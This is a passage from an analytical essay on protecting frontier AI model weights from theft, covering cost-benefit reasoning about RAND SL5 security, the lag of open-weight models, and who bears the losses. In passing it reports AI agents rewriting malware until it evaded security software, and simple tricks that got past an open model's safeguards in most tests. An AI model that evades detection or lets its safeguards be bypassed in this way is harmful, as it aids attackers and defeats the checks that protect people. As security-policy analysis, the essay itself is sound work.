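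Koessler and colleagues would give estimates a larger role if the estimates became more reliable. Until then, their proposal lets a board overrule an estimate, which means the board can also ignore it. This is a drawback because one of their reasons for setting risk thresholds is to make sure that someone acts on the results.

### Whether a range can support any conclusion

A critic could say that this flexibility makes the analysis worthless, because the uncertainty lets a company get the result it wants and make it look scientific. Under minimax regret, an executive who wants maximal protection can raise the top of the range, and a finance director who doesn't want to pay for it can lower it. Koessler and colleagues see the same danger in risk thresholds, which give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

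A single estimate is no safer than a range. A security chief who reports 9% instead of 14% also changes the recommendation, and the board may never learn that the difference mattered. With a range, the board can at least ask how far either end would have to move to reverse the decision. If the range is 2% to 30% and the loss is $200 billion, minimax regret favours maximal protection unless the top of the range falls below 21.75%. A finance director who wants less protection then has to explain why a breach probability of 25% is implausible.

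The developer can choose its decision rule and acceptable level of risk before anyone produces an estimate, which makes it harder to declare an inconvenient result acceptable afterwards. Koessler and colleagues also suggest using a diverse group of outside assessors, and asking separate people to estimate separate steps. Someone who estimates only the chance of copying a file unnoticed can't easily steer the overall estimate towards a particular answer. A company could still choose assessors who share its views, so regulators might have to check the estimates themselves.

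The most demanding test of a conclusion is to make assumptions that favour the other side. Mueller and Stewart did this by assuming that the new counterterrorism spending had been dramatically effective, then arguing that it still wasn't justified. A supporter of maximal protection could assume that the breach probability is only 2%, and that maximal protection costs $20 billion a year and cuts that probability by 70% instead of 90%. Maximal protection would still be better than strong protection if a theft would cost more than about $4.9 trillion, so the conclusion holds for a $10 trillion loss.

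If the loss would be $200 billion, the choice between strong and maximal protection depends on the assumptions. Under those least favorable to maximal protection, it costs $19.5 billion a year more than strong protection and prevents less than $1 billion in additional expected loss. If the breach probability is 30% and maximal protection costs $5 billion and cuts the risk by 90%, it costs an extra $4.5 billion and prevents an additional $24 billion in expected loss. Whoever sets the range of assumptions can then decide the outcome, so the developer should either pay for evidence that narrows the range or tell the board that the evidence supports both choices.

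## Whether maximal protection can be bought, and at what cost

The case for maximal protection assumes that a developer can buy it and that the price is small compared with the loss. The price in the three-option example, $10 billion a year, is invented. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, however much they spent, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Several groups have since worked out in more detail what SL5 would involve. Their plans suggest that a developer would need years of preparation as well as money, and would have to accept tight limits on how its staff and customers use the model.

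### Plans for reaching SL5

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published a proposal, written by some of the researchers who devised RAND's scale, for a national "sprint" towards SL5. The US government would begin with a feasibility study, then build small prototype data centres that run finished models but don't train them, and finally build full-scale facilities. It would own these facilities and operate them in partnership with companies. IFP estimates that the full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and expects coordination across government to take two to three years. It warns that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years away from being able to do it.

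The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still a preliminary draft, focuses on preparations that developers must start years ahead, such as secure buildings and hardware orders. The group wants developers who have made these preparations to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

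The draft leaves some large problems unsolved. Nobody can reliably detect hostile material that a skilled attacker has hidden in training data. Private companies may be unable to vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help. Current AI chips are also not secure enough. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to keep a model's memory private, and the makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

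RAND is now more optimistic than it was in 2024 about protecting facilities that only do inference, which means running a finished model. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for such a facility at SL5. The design divides the system into isolated parts, uses data diodes (devices that let data through in one direction only), and relies on mathematical proof to check the most sensitive components. RAND concludes that builders could start today with proven technologies. But the facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet tested the claim on a working building.

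A secure place to run a model also protects only the copies inside it. Suppose a model spends six months in training and eighteen months in use, and the yearly breach probability is 5% under strong protection and 1% under maximal protection. The chance of a breach over the two years is about 10% if protection is strong throughout and 2% if it is maximal throughout. If the developer trains the model under strong protection and then moves it to a facility like RAND's, the chance is about 4%. That is three quarters of the possible reduction, but the developer gets it only if it keeps no copies elsewhere, such as in an ordinary data centre that serves customers.

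### What a developer would have to give up

The network in the SL5 draft has no connection to the outside world, and the weights stay in sealed areas within it called weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site and has a physical limit on how much data can leave. The limit works because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. If only one gigabyte a day can leave the enclave, a thief who has defeated every other defence still needs about five and a half years to send the whole file out.

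Limits like this also obstruct legitimate work. An online service that answers 100 million questions a day, at three kilobytes an answer, sends out 300 gigabytes a day, so a developer could not run it behind a one-gigabyte limit. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers could steal them in less than a week. An isolated network could not serve online customers at all. The developer would have to sell access to a less dangerous model or leave its best model outside the strongest defences.

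Training would also be harder. When developers spread a training run over several sites, the sites exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. Under the draft, any data above an enclave's limit has to travel between sites on encrypted physical media. The Task Force accepts that this might make training across distant sites infeasible. It suggests, speculatively, that for some kinds of training the sites could synchronise once a day by exchanging physical media.

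These restrictions are less of a burden if the developer mainly uses the model itself. The Task Force has in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, and expects that company to get more and more of a model's value from internal research instead of sales. Such a company could manage without outside connections more easily than one that depends on customers, but it would also lose the most from any measure that slowed its research.

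TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes Edouard Harris, a co-author of the report it covers, who fears that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" because nobody can retrofit them to the necessary standard. If Harris is right, a developer that builds ordinary data centres while it puts off the decision is making SL5 more expensive.

### Where the leading developers stand

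The cost also depends on how much security a developer still has to add. The *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, relied on two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it, according to the agency's story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Faisal reports that Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but the rating could be too high as well as too low, because an outsider can miss weaknesses as well as defences.

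Anthropic published a Risk Report in August 2026, which a security blog summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In appendix 6.4, Anthropic says it designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, as are states that use new combinations of zero-days (flaws that a software's makers don't yet know about). Anthropic adds that no leading developer can stop these attackers.

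Excluding insiders matters because RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover them. In 2025, Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. A disgruntled engineer could easily meet that definition. Anthropic may therefore fall short of SL3 by its own description, regardless of what RAND could see from outside.

The appendix also lists ten controls that Anthropic uses, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hourly logins for staff with special privileges on cloud systems. The SL5 draft has stricter versions of the first two, so some of the work towards SL5 has begun. Outsiders can't tell how much, because Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls.

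Anthropic expects protection to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through normal access, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Because RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, a developer may have to spend more every year to stay at the same level.

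### The cost of slower research

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies could do much more, and that their spending on security doesn't match their warnings about risk. This suggests that part of the gap is a choice. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gives a possible reason for that choice in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He thinks AI companies care less about the direct costs of security, such as staff and hardware, than about being slowed down.

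The weights are safer when fewer employees can access them, but this restriction makes it harder for some people to contribute. Dividing research into compartments limits what any one spy can learn, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake or suggest an idea. Brundage considers a measure untenable if it would slow a company's work by half or annoy researchers so much that they left for a competitor. When he wrote, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival.

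Most individual measures have much smaller effects, but introducing them all at once would be very disruptive, so companies tighten security a little at a time. Brundage expected this to be too slow to stop the most capable states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he thought were coming soon. Some traditional government security methods could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect. For example, if American AI companies hired only people with security clearances, they would lose many of the non-citizens they depend on.

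Competition has already led Anthropic to change its policy. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to hold a model back if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. In version 3.0, published in early 2026, Anthropic stopped making such commitments unilaterally. It argued, and still argues, that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

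One argument for the change is that a company shouldn't promise a level of security it may be unable to achieve. Suppose a company has promised SL5 for any model that can automate AI research, and it builds such a model before SL5 exists. It must then stop work, break its promise, or find a reason to say that the model can't automate AI research. The third option is the easiest, and it would corrupt the company's judgement of its own models.

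Critics can reply that a commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep. The security team can cite it when researchers complain about delays. Without it, the team has to win a separate argument for every measure, and someone can always point to a rival that is moving faster. People outside the company may also have relied on the promise when deciding whether to join the company or press for regulation. Both sides have a point, but the critics' argument is weaker for SL5 than for measures a developer could put in place now, because SL5 depends on chips that nobody has designed, and pressure within the company can't produce them.

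Maximal protection at one developer prevents less harm if the thieves it stops steal an equally dangerous model from a rival instead. Suppose the loss is $10 trillion. If half of those thieves turn to a rival, maximal protection prevents half as much harm, and the switching point doubles from 0.24% to about 0.48%. If nine in ten do, the switching point rises to about 2.4%, which is inside the experts' range of 2% to 30%.

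### How the price changes the switching point

In the three-option example, the switching point between strong and maximal protection rises in proportion to the extra cost of maximal protection, which should include the cost of delay. Suppose a year of full-speed research is worth $380 billion to the developer, and maximal protection costs $10 billion a year plus whatever the developer loses through slower work.

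| Research slowdown | Yearly cost of maximal protection ($ billion) | Switching point for a $10 trillion loss | Switching point for a $200 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.24% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 48 | 1.2% | 59% |
| 25% | 105 | 2.6% | Never worth buying |
| 50% | 200 | 5.0% | Never worth buying |

If maximal protection costs $200 billion a year, the experts' disagreement matters even with $10 trillion at stake. An expert who puts the probability of a breach at 2% should vote for strong protection, and one who puts it at 30% should vote for maximal protection. If those two values are equally likely, learning which is right is worth about $60 billion a year, compared with nothing at the original price.

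The argument for ignoring the estimate still holds at a fairly high price, though. With a $10 trillion loss, maximal protection is justified at any breach probability from 2% to 30%, as long as it costs less than about $80 billion a year, which corresponds to a slowdown of about 19%. IFP's tens of billions for facilities, spread over several years, would be well within that limit, but a severe slowdown would exceed it.

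The developer may also be overstating the cost of delay. If it loses $190 billion because customers go to a competitor, the competitor gains much of that money, so the cost to society is smaller. People who think AI research is moving too fast might count some of the delay as a benefit. A board that answers to shareholders will probably count the full $190 billion, while a government has good reason to count less. The two could therefore choose different levels of protection even if they used the same breach probability.

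Research on the slowdown may be more useful than research on the breach probability. Suppose the developer is sure that the breach probability is 3%, but thinks maximal protection is equally likely to cause no slowdown or a 50% slowdown. With a $10 trillion loss, maximal protection has an average total cost of $135 billion a year, compared with $150.5 billion for strong protection. If the developer could learn the slowdown before choosing, its average cost would fall to about $95 billion, so the information is worth about $40 billion a year. It could learn a lot about the slowdown by moving one research team into an isolated network for a few months and measuring how much work it gets done. Brundage similarly argues that nobody knows how cheap weight security could become, and that the best way to find out is to run pilots and share the results.

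### What to buy if SL5 isn't available

A developer that can't yet buy maximal protection at any price still has to choose among partial steps. Suppose it already has strong protection, and another control would remove a tenth of the remaining risk for $1 billion a year. With a $10 trillion loss, the control is worth buying if the breach probability at baseline is above 0.2%, so every expert in the example should support it. They should also support most other controls of similar price and effect, so the developer has to rank the controls by path shares and effectiveness.

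Brundage would prioritise protecting model weights over research secrets. An employee can memorise a research idea and pass it on in a sentence or two, but nobody can memorise terabytes of weights. Almost everyone who uses a model, including most of the company's own researchers, can work through an interface that doesn't give them access to the weights. Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure internet communication. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet the organisations that hold them routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. The comparison is encouraging, but a key is tiny and can be locked inside a single device, whereas a leading model runs on large numbers of chips that many more people have to install and maintain.

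The developer also has to decide whether to start preparing for SL5 before it needs it. Suppose the slow items, such as buildings and special hardware, cost $20 billion, and having them ready cuts the time needed to activate maximal protection from three years to six months. If the breach probability is 2%, the loss is $10 trillion and maximal protection costs $10 billion a year to run, a year of strong protection has an expected cost about $70 billion higher than a year of maximal protection. Waiting an extra two and a half years would therefore add about $176 billion in expected cost.

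A developer that prepares now spends $20 billion whether or not it ever needs SL5. One that waits spends nothing unless it needs SL5, in which case it pays the $20 billion later and also bears the $176 billion. Preparing now is cheaper if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 10%. If the breach probability is 30%, that threshold falls to less than 1%. Both thresholds assume that the preparation works. Given the open problems in the SL5 draft, a developer could build the right walls and still lack the right chips, and a serious chance of that would raise both thresholds.

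### Who should pay

People who want SL5 can also answer that a high price is a reason to share the cost. IFP argues that companies underinvest in security because they suffer only a fraction of the harm from a compromised AI system, and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind those that don't. Brundage makes the standard argument for public research, that companies spend less on security breakthroughs than is best for society because they can't capture all the benefits. He would start with better confidential computing, which protects data inside a chip while the chip processes it, and with free, well-documented designs for interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it.

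Suppose maximal protection costs each of five developers $10 billion a year, and half of that pays for research and designs that all five could use. Working separately, they would spend $50 billion a year in total. If they shared the common half, they would spend $30 billion, or $6 billion each. For a $200 billion loss, the switching point would then fall from 11.9% to about 6.9%. If a government paid for the common half, the switching point would fall to about 5.6%.

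Public money does less to offset delays. Researchers may leave because they dislike working in a secure building, even if the government paid for it. A rule that applied to every leading developer would help more, because a company falls less far behind if its rivals have to slow down too. Neuberger thinks governments should require AI companies to do more. But a national rule wouldn't bind foreign competitors, and it might drive some researchers abroad. IFP avoids part of this difficulty by asking the government to develop the tools for SL5 without requiring anyone to use them yet.

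Government involvement doesn't guarantee security either. On the day of the report about OpenAI and Anthropic, the *New York Times* reported that hackers with ties to China were suspected of using an AI tool to break into networks at several American agencies, including sensitive ones at the CIA and FBI. (Reuters could not verify that report either.) Brundage acknowledges a long list of such failures, including the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz despite serious precautions. His counterexample is nuclear weapons, which many dangerous people want and governments have protected fairly well. Protecting them took billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years of work.

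The early stages of IFP's plan can go ahead before this disagreement is settled. A feasibility study and a few small prototypes would cost far less than full-scale facilities, and they would show how much SL5 costs to build and how much it slows the people who work under it. The prototypes could also be used in an emergency to secure a model that its developer found to be dangerous only after training it.

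## How large the loss from theft would be, and who would bear it

In the three-option example, one expert puts the breach probability at 2% and another puts it at 30%. They have to settle their disagreement if a theft would cost $200 billion, but can ignore it if the theft would cost $10 trillion. Both figures are hypothetical. Anyone who argues that precise probability estimates are unnecessary is relying on some figure for the loss, and nobody can measure the actual loss, because there is no known theft of model weights.

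The loss figure also involves probabilities, because the harm depends on what happens after the theft. Suppose a state steals a model, and the developer's analysts make these guesses.

| Result of the theft | Chance | Harm if it happens | Contribution to the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state uses the model for spying and military work | 80% | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| The state's own AI research catches up | 30% | $200 billion | $60 billion |
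| Someone uses the copy to cause a catastrophe | 1% | $10 trillion | $100 billion |

The average loss is $200 billion, and half of it comes from the 1% chance of a catastrophe. If that chance is 0.1%, the average falls to $110 billion, and the switching point between strong and maximal protection rises from 11.9% to about 22%. If it is 10%, the average is $1.1 trillion and the switching point is about 2.2%. Those two switching points are near the ends of the experts' range, so a developer that can't tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10% doesn't know how much its breach probability matters. To get an average of $10 trillion, the analysts would have to believe that a theft almost always leads to a catastrophe of that size or sometimes leads to something far worse.

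### How a stolen copy could cause harm

Many people want to misuse capable models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group linked to Russian espionage used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it evaded detection. In another, criminals used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks. Anthropic could disrupt these operations because they ran through its own service, whereas a stolen copy would run elsewhere.

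A thief who can beat strong protection is probably a state, and a state that good at hacking gains less from an AI hacker than a small criminal gang would. The people who would gain most from a model without safeguards are mostly the least able to steal one, so they would need the thief to pass it on.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of possible motives, Banerjee suggests that a thief might sell the weights to other governments, perhaps for more than $100 million, or publish them out of a belief that AI should be open. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish, because discovery of the theft would harm them diplomatically. The developer could prove that a published model was its own if it had trained the model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase. Deliberate publication therefore seems much less likely than private use, but a copy could also leak from the thief, whose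 security may be no better than the developer's.

The amount of harm that wider misuse would cause is very uncertain, especially in biology. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a good reason for safeguards, but such test results are compatible with a chance of 0.1% or 10%.

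A state that steals a model will almost certainly use it, so the main uncertainty about this kind of theft is how to value the result. If a rival's spies use the model to translate and sort intercepted messages faster, the rival gains and its targets lose. A government would count all of its own side's loss. Someone concerned with the whole world might treat part of that loss as a transfer to the rival, unless the shift in power made war or repression more likely.

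The last route is for the thief to use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research. Weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it, so Banerjee expects a thief to learn few research secrets from them directly. If the model made research five times as fast and the thief used it for six months, the thief would do 30 months' worth of research and gain two years. A thief with too few chips to run many copies might only double its speed and gain six months. The developer would be using the same model, so the theft might not put the thief ahead, but it could prevent the developer from extending its lead. This route requires the model to be good at research and the thief to have enough computers, and a leading state could meet both conditions more easily than anyone else.

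### How much of the harm the theft adds

Protecting a model's weights prevents only the harm that theft would add. Suppose a stolen model would let people do $1 trillion of harm over the next year, spread evenly, and an open-weight model matches it after three months. From then on, people could do the same harm with a free download. The theft therefore adds only the first $250 billion, and the other $750 billion would happen even if the developer guarded its weights perfectly.

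Open-weight models are currently about three months behind closed models on general tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. As of 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

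The gap appears to be wider for cyberattacks, which matter more here. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, bases that estimate on tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested earlier models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Tests with public questions can make open models look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private questions. The private results are probably a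 better guide to what a thief would gain.

The table applies these gaps to the model that would allow $1 trillion of harm a year.

| Months until an open model catches up | Harm due to the theft | Switching point between strong and maximal protection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $250 billion | 9.5% |
| 6.5 | $542 billion | 4.4% |
| 9 | $750 billion | 3.2% |
| 12 or more | $1 trillion | 2.4% |

In every row, the expert who estimates a 2% breach probability would vote for strong protection, and the expert who estimates 30% would vote for maximal protection. With this much harm at stake, the developer still needs to know its breach probability even if it measures the gap more precisely. If the model would allow $10 trillion of harm a year, a three-month gap leaves $2.5 trillion of harm and a switching point of just under 1%, so both experts would vote for maximal protection. Their disagreement would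 matter only if the gap shrank to about six weeks.

Open models have led some people to conclude that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. Uren (2026) takes this view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, as do the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries. Recent evidence supports it for the abilities that open models already have. In a test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.3's predecessor refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. A criminal who can use these models has little need for a stolen one that is only slightly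 better.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, narrows the gap further. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. According to their joint advisory, the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 through ordinary accounts, cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries. The agencies said this substantially shortened the companies' development times and cut their training costs, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

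Distillation could change the value of theft. In one of the agencies' examples, Moonshot AI used a large amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Raschka found to be 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released. If a rival can get that close by training on a model's answers, guarding the weights protects only the developer's remaining lead. But the agencies also advise developers to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they receive. If that works, open models may fall further behind, and a theft would add more harm than it does now.

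### Why the gap may understate the harm

A model is usually worth stealing before customers can use it. Raschka counts the gap from the day a closed model becomes available, and notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, and a thief takes it on the first day, a three-month gap gives the thief six months. Outsiders also cannot distil an unreleased model, so the developer's security is the main obstacle to getting it. Banerjee considers theft most worthwhile in this case, provided the model can speed up AI research.

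A spy who keeps access to the developer's systems could also copy each new model as it appears. The open models would catch up with each stolen model after three months, but by then the thief would have the next one. In the $1 trillion example, the harm due to theft could return to the full $1 trillion a year.

The early months may also be the worst. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyberattack abilities, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has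 an interest in this comparison, but AISI also treats the gap between the two releases as time for defenders to prepare.

A thief who had taken Mythos Preview at the start would have been attacking software that nobody had yet repaired. If $600 billion of the year's $1 trillion of harm would fall in the first three months, the theft is responsible for $600 billion, rather than the $250 billion it would be if the harm were spread evenly over the year. If defenders would have used those three months to prevent a catastrophe, the theft caused all of it, but if the catastrophe would have happened three months later anyway, the theft only brought it forward.

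Ryan Greenblatt thinks Anthropic has underrated the danger of theft. In May 2025, shortly before it activated its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against employees with access to systems that process the weights. It considered theft a small part of the risk that amateurs would use a model to make weapons. Greenblatt disagreed, because someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and the copies could then spread and become more dangerous as people learned to get more out of them. Anthropic also thought that the risks from a model able to replace a junior AI researcher didn't depend on theft. Greenblatt argued that such a model could also speed up AI research considerably for a hostile or careless group that stole it. He added that ASL-3 had to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, which might not happen until it made AI research about five times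 as fast.

But Greenblatt's guess about the models of that time is closer to the example's smaller loss than to its larger one. He thought that without any safeguards, they would cause around 50,000 deaths a year on average. At $10 million per death, that is $500 billion a year, but it covers misuse by everyone in the world, and one thief with a private copy would probably do less harm. He argues for tighter security mainly because of what later models will be able to do, and models have improved a great deal since then.

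### When the average loss has no limit

The largest possible losses are the hardest to estimate, and they can also dominate the expected loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the economist Martin Weitzman derived what he called the dismal theorem, which says that under certain conditions the expected loss grows without bound.

1. Nobody knows exactly how widely the possible outcomes vary. Analysts have to estimate the spread from limited evidence.
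2. Averaging over the possible spreads makes extreme outcomes more likely than a single best guess would suggest. The distribution becomes fat-tailed, which means that the chance of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. More evidence helps, but it never removes this effect completely.
3. The poorer people become, the more each further dollar of loss hurts them. In Weitzman's model, this has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.
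4. If the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, adding ever worse outcomes keeps raising the average, and it never settles at a finite number.

A simplified example in dollars shows how much the estimated loss depends on the probability and size of the largest losses. Suppose every theft costs at least $20 billion, and the analyst has to decide how likely much larger losses are and what the largest loss to include is. The columns differ in how much less likely a loss is assumed to be when it is ten times larger.

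| Largest loss counted | Average loss if 100 times less likely | If 10 times less likely | If about 3 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $38 billion | $66 billion | $106 billion |
| $10 trillion | $40 billion | $144 billion | $874 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | $40 billion | $236 billion | $8.9 trillion |

In the column with the thinnest tail, the worst cases hardly affect the average loss. In the column with the fattest tail, raising the limit from $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion makes the average ten times as large and lowers the switching point between strong and maximal protection from 2.7% to 0.27%. An analyst could therefore remove a developer's need for a good estimate of breach probability just by raising the limit. Evidence about past thefts could not show which column is right.

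In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the economist William Nordhaus (2009) agrees that Weitzman makes an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and fails for many kinds of uncertainty. Nordhaus (2010) explains that those conditions concern both the distribution and people's aversion to risk. The average is finite if the tail thins out quickly enough, as in the first column, or if there is any limit on how bad an outcome can be. People who cross a busy road to save a minute evidently don't treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad, so the third step of the argument is doubtful.

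Weitzman (2011) was far more committed to the "simple basic ideas" behind his approach than to the particular mathematics he first used to set them out. It seems right to apply the approach to theft of weights in the same way. The loss presumably has some limit and, as with the argument from ruin, an infinite loss wouldn't favour SL5 over anything weaker. But the basic ideas still imply that a developer's average loss may depend mostly on an unexamined assumption about the worst cases.

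The fat tail also has to be in the harm caused by the theft itself. Even if the total harm from AI has a fat tail, the harm added by a stolen copy may have a thinner one, because some of the worst outcomes could come from open models, rivals or the developer's own mistakes.

### Catastrophe on both sides

Maximal protection might make a catastrophe more likely. If it slows the developer down, a less careful rival could be the first to build an extremely powerful model, or a hostile state could gain a lasting military advantage. People who fear those outcomes can make the same precautionary argument against maximal protection that others make for it. A developer that had to avoid every action that might lead to disaster could choose neither maximal protection nor anything weaker.

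Comparing the probabilities of the two catastrophes gives an answer, but that answer then depends on the breach probability. In the three-option example, strong protection prevents 50% of the thefts that would happen at baseline and maximal protection prevents 90%, so moving from strong to maximal prevents another 40%. Suppose a theft and a lost lead would each cost $10 trillion. If the breach probability is 2% a year, that move lowers the chance of a catastrophe from theft by 0.8 percentage points. After allowing for its extra price, maximal protection is worth buying only if the delay adds less than about 0.7 points to the chance of a catastrophe from losing the lead. If the breach probability is 30%, that limit rises to about 11.9 points.

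Someone who thinks the delay would add two points should therefore vote for strong protection if the breach probability is 2% and for maximal protection if it is 30%. The two experts' disagreement matters again, even though the loss from theft is still $10 trillion. This is probably the most serious objection to ignoring the estimate, because the comparison hardly changes if both catastrophes cost ten times as much.

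The danger from theft is better established than the danger from delay. Theft immediately gives a rival the developer's current model, so wanting to preserve a lead is also a strong reason to prevent theft. A delay only gives the rival a chance to catch up, and the rival would still have to build something dangerous and then use it badly. Delay could also reduce the risk of catastrophe, if the developer or society used the time to make the technology safer. Someone who thinks so should subtract points instead of adding them, which strengthens the case for maximal protection. The developer can also limit the delay by applying the most disruptive measures only to its most dangerous model.

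### The developer's loss and everyone else's

The loss discussed so far includes harm to everyone, but the developer that decides how much protection to buy would bear only part of it. The targets of the operations that Anthropic disrupted included Ukrainian officials, drone manufacturers and an airline with tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic had to investigate, but other people lost their data.

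The developer's own loss from a theft might be fairly small. Banerjee doubts that a thief could take the developer's customers by selling access to the stolen model, because the developer has more computing power and lower costs, and could release a better model in response. The developer would still lose some of its lead and might face lawsuits or new regulation. In the worst case, the company would fail, but its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, however much harm the theft does to others.

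The table shows the breach probability at which each level of protection becomes the best choice, depending on whose losses the developer counts.

| Loss counted | Strong protection is worth buying above | Maximal protection is worth buying above |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion: the developer loses some of its lead | 5% | Never |
| $200 billion: the developer loses its whole value | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| $10 trillion: all the harm to society | 0.01% | 0.24% |

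If the developer is worth $200 billion, its board has good reason to pay for a better estimate of breach probability. A government that counts the full $10 trillion loss has no use for one, even if it agrees with the board on every fact about the attackers. Some of the dispute over precision may arise because security staff and investors consider only the company's losses, while people concerned with public safety consider losses worldwide.

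The board's choice can be very expensive for everyone else. Suppose the breach probability is 5%. A developer that counts only its own possible loss would choose strong protection, with an expected cost of $5.5 billion a year, over maximal protection, with an expected cost of $11 billion. Society's expected cost is $250.5 billion a year under strong protection and $60 billion under maximal protection. Choosing strong protection therefore saves the developer an expected $5.5 billion a year but raises society's expected cost by $190.5 billion.

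Lawsuits could make a developer bear only part of the loss from a theft. If courts made it pay for all the harm, it would run out of money after the first $200 billion, and insurers would be unlikely to cover the remaining $9.8 trillion. This limit matters less for a developer owned by a much larger company. If the parent company could lose $3 trillion, maximal protection would be worth buying at any breach probability above about 0.8%, and the experts' disagreement would no longer matter to its board. A small developer with an equally dangerous model has less to lose, so it has less reason to protect the model.

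Some developers say they care about more than their shareholders' money. If a board means this, it should use the $10 trillion figure, but it would then be spending $10 billion a year mainly for other people's benefit, and its competitors might not do the same. Investors may tolerate that for a while, particularly if they think a theft would bring strict regulation.

A national government also bears only part of the loss, but this affects its decision less than the developer's. If half of a $10 trillion catastrophe fell on other countries, a government that counted only its own citizens would still find maximal protection worth buying at breach probabilities above about 0.5%. The government could change the developer's choice by paying for the protection. If the breach probability is 5%, a subsidy of slightly more than $5.5 billion a year would be enough. A subsidy of $9.5 billion would cover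 the whole price difference between strong and maximal protection, so it would work at any breach probability and the government would not need to estimate one.

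## Whether numbers persuade boards and regulators

A government that counts the full $10 trillion loss can choose maximal protection without a better estimate of breach probability, but it may want one to persuade other people. A security chief has to convince a finance director, and an official who wants a new rule has to convince legislators. Some people defend precise estimates because they think a number would sway uninformed decision-makers, though they concede that it wouldn't change an informed decision.

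If the breach probability is 5% and a theft would cost the world $10 trillion, a developer that moves from strong to maximal protection lowers society's expected cost by $190.5 billion a year. An estimate that made its board one percentage point more likely to make that move would be worth about $1.9 billion a year, even though the estimate's value of information is zero.

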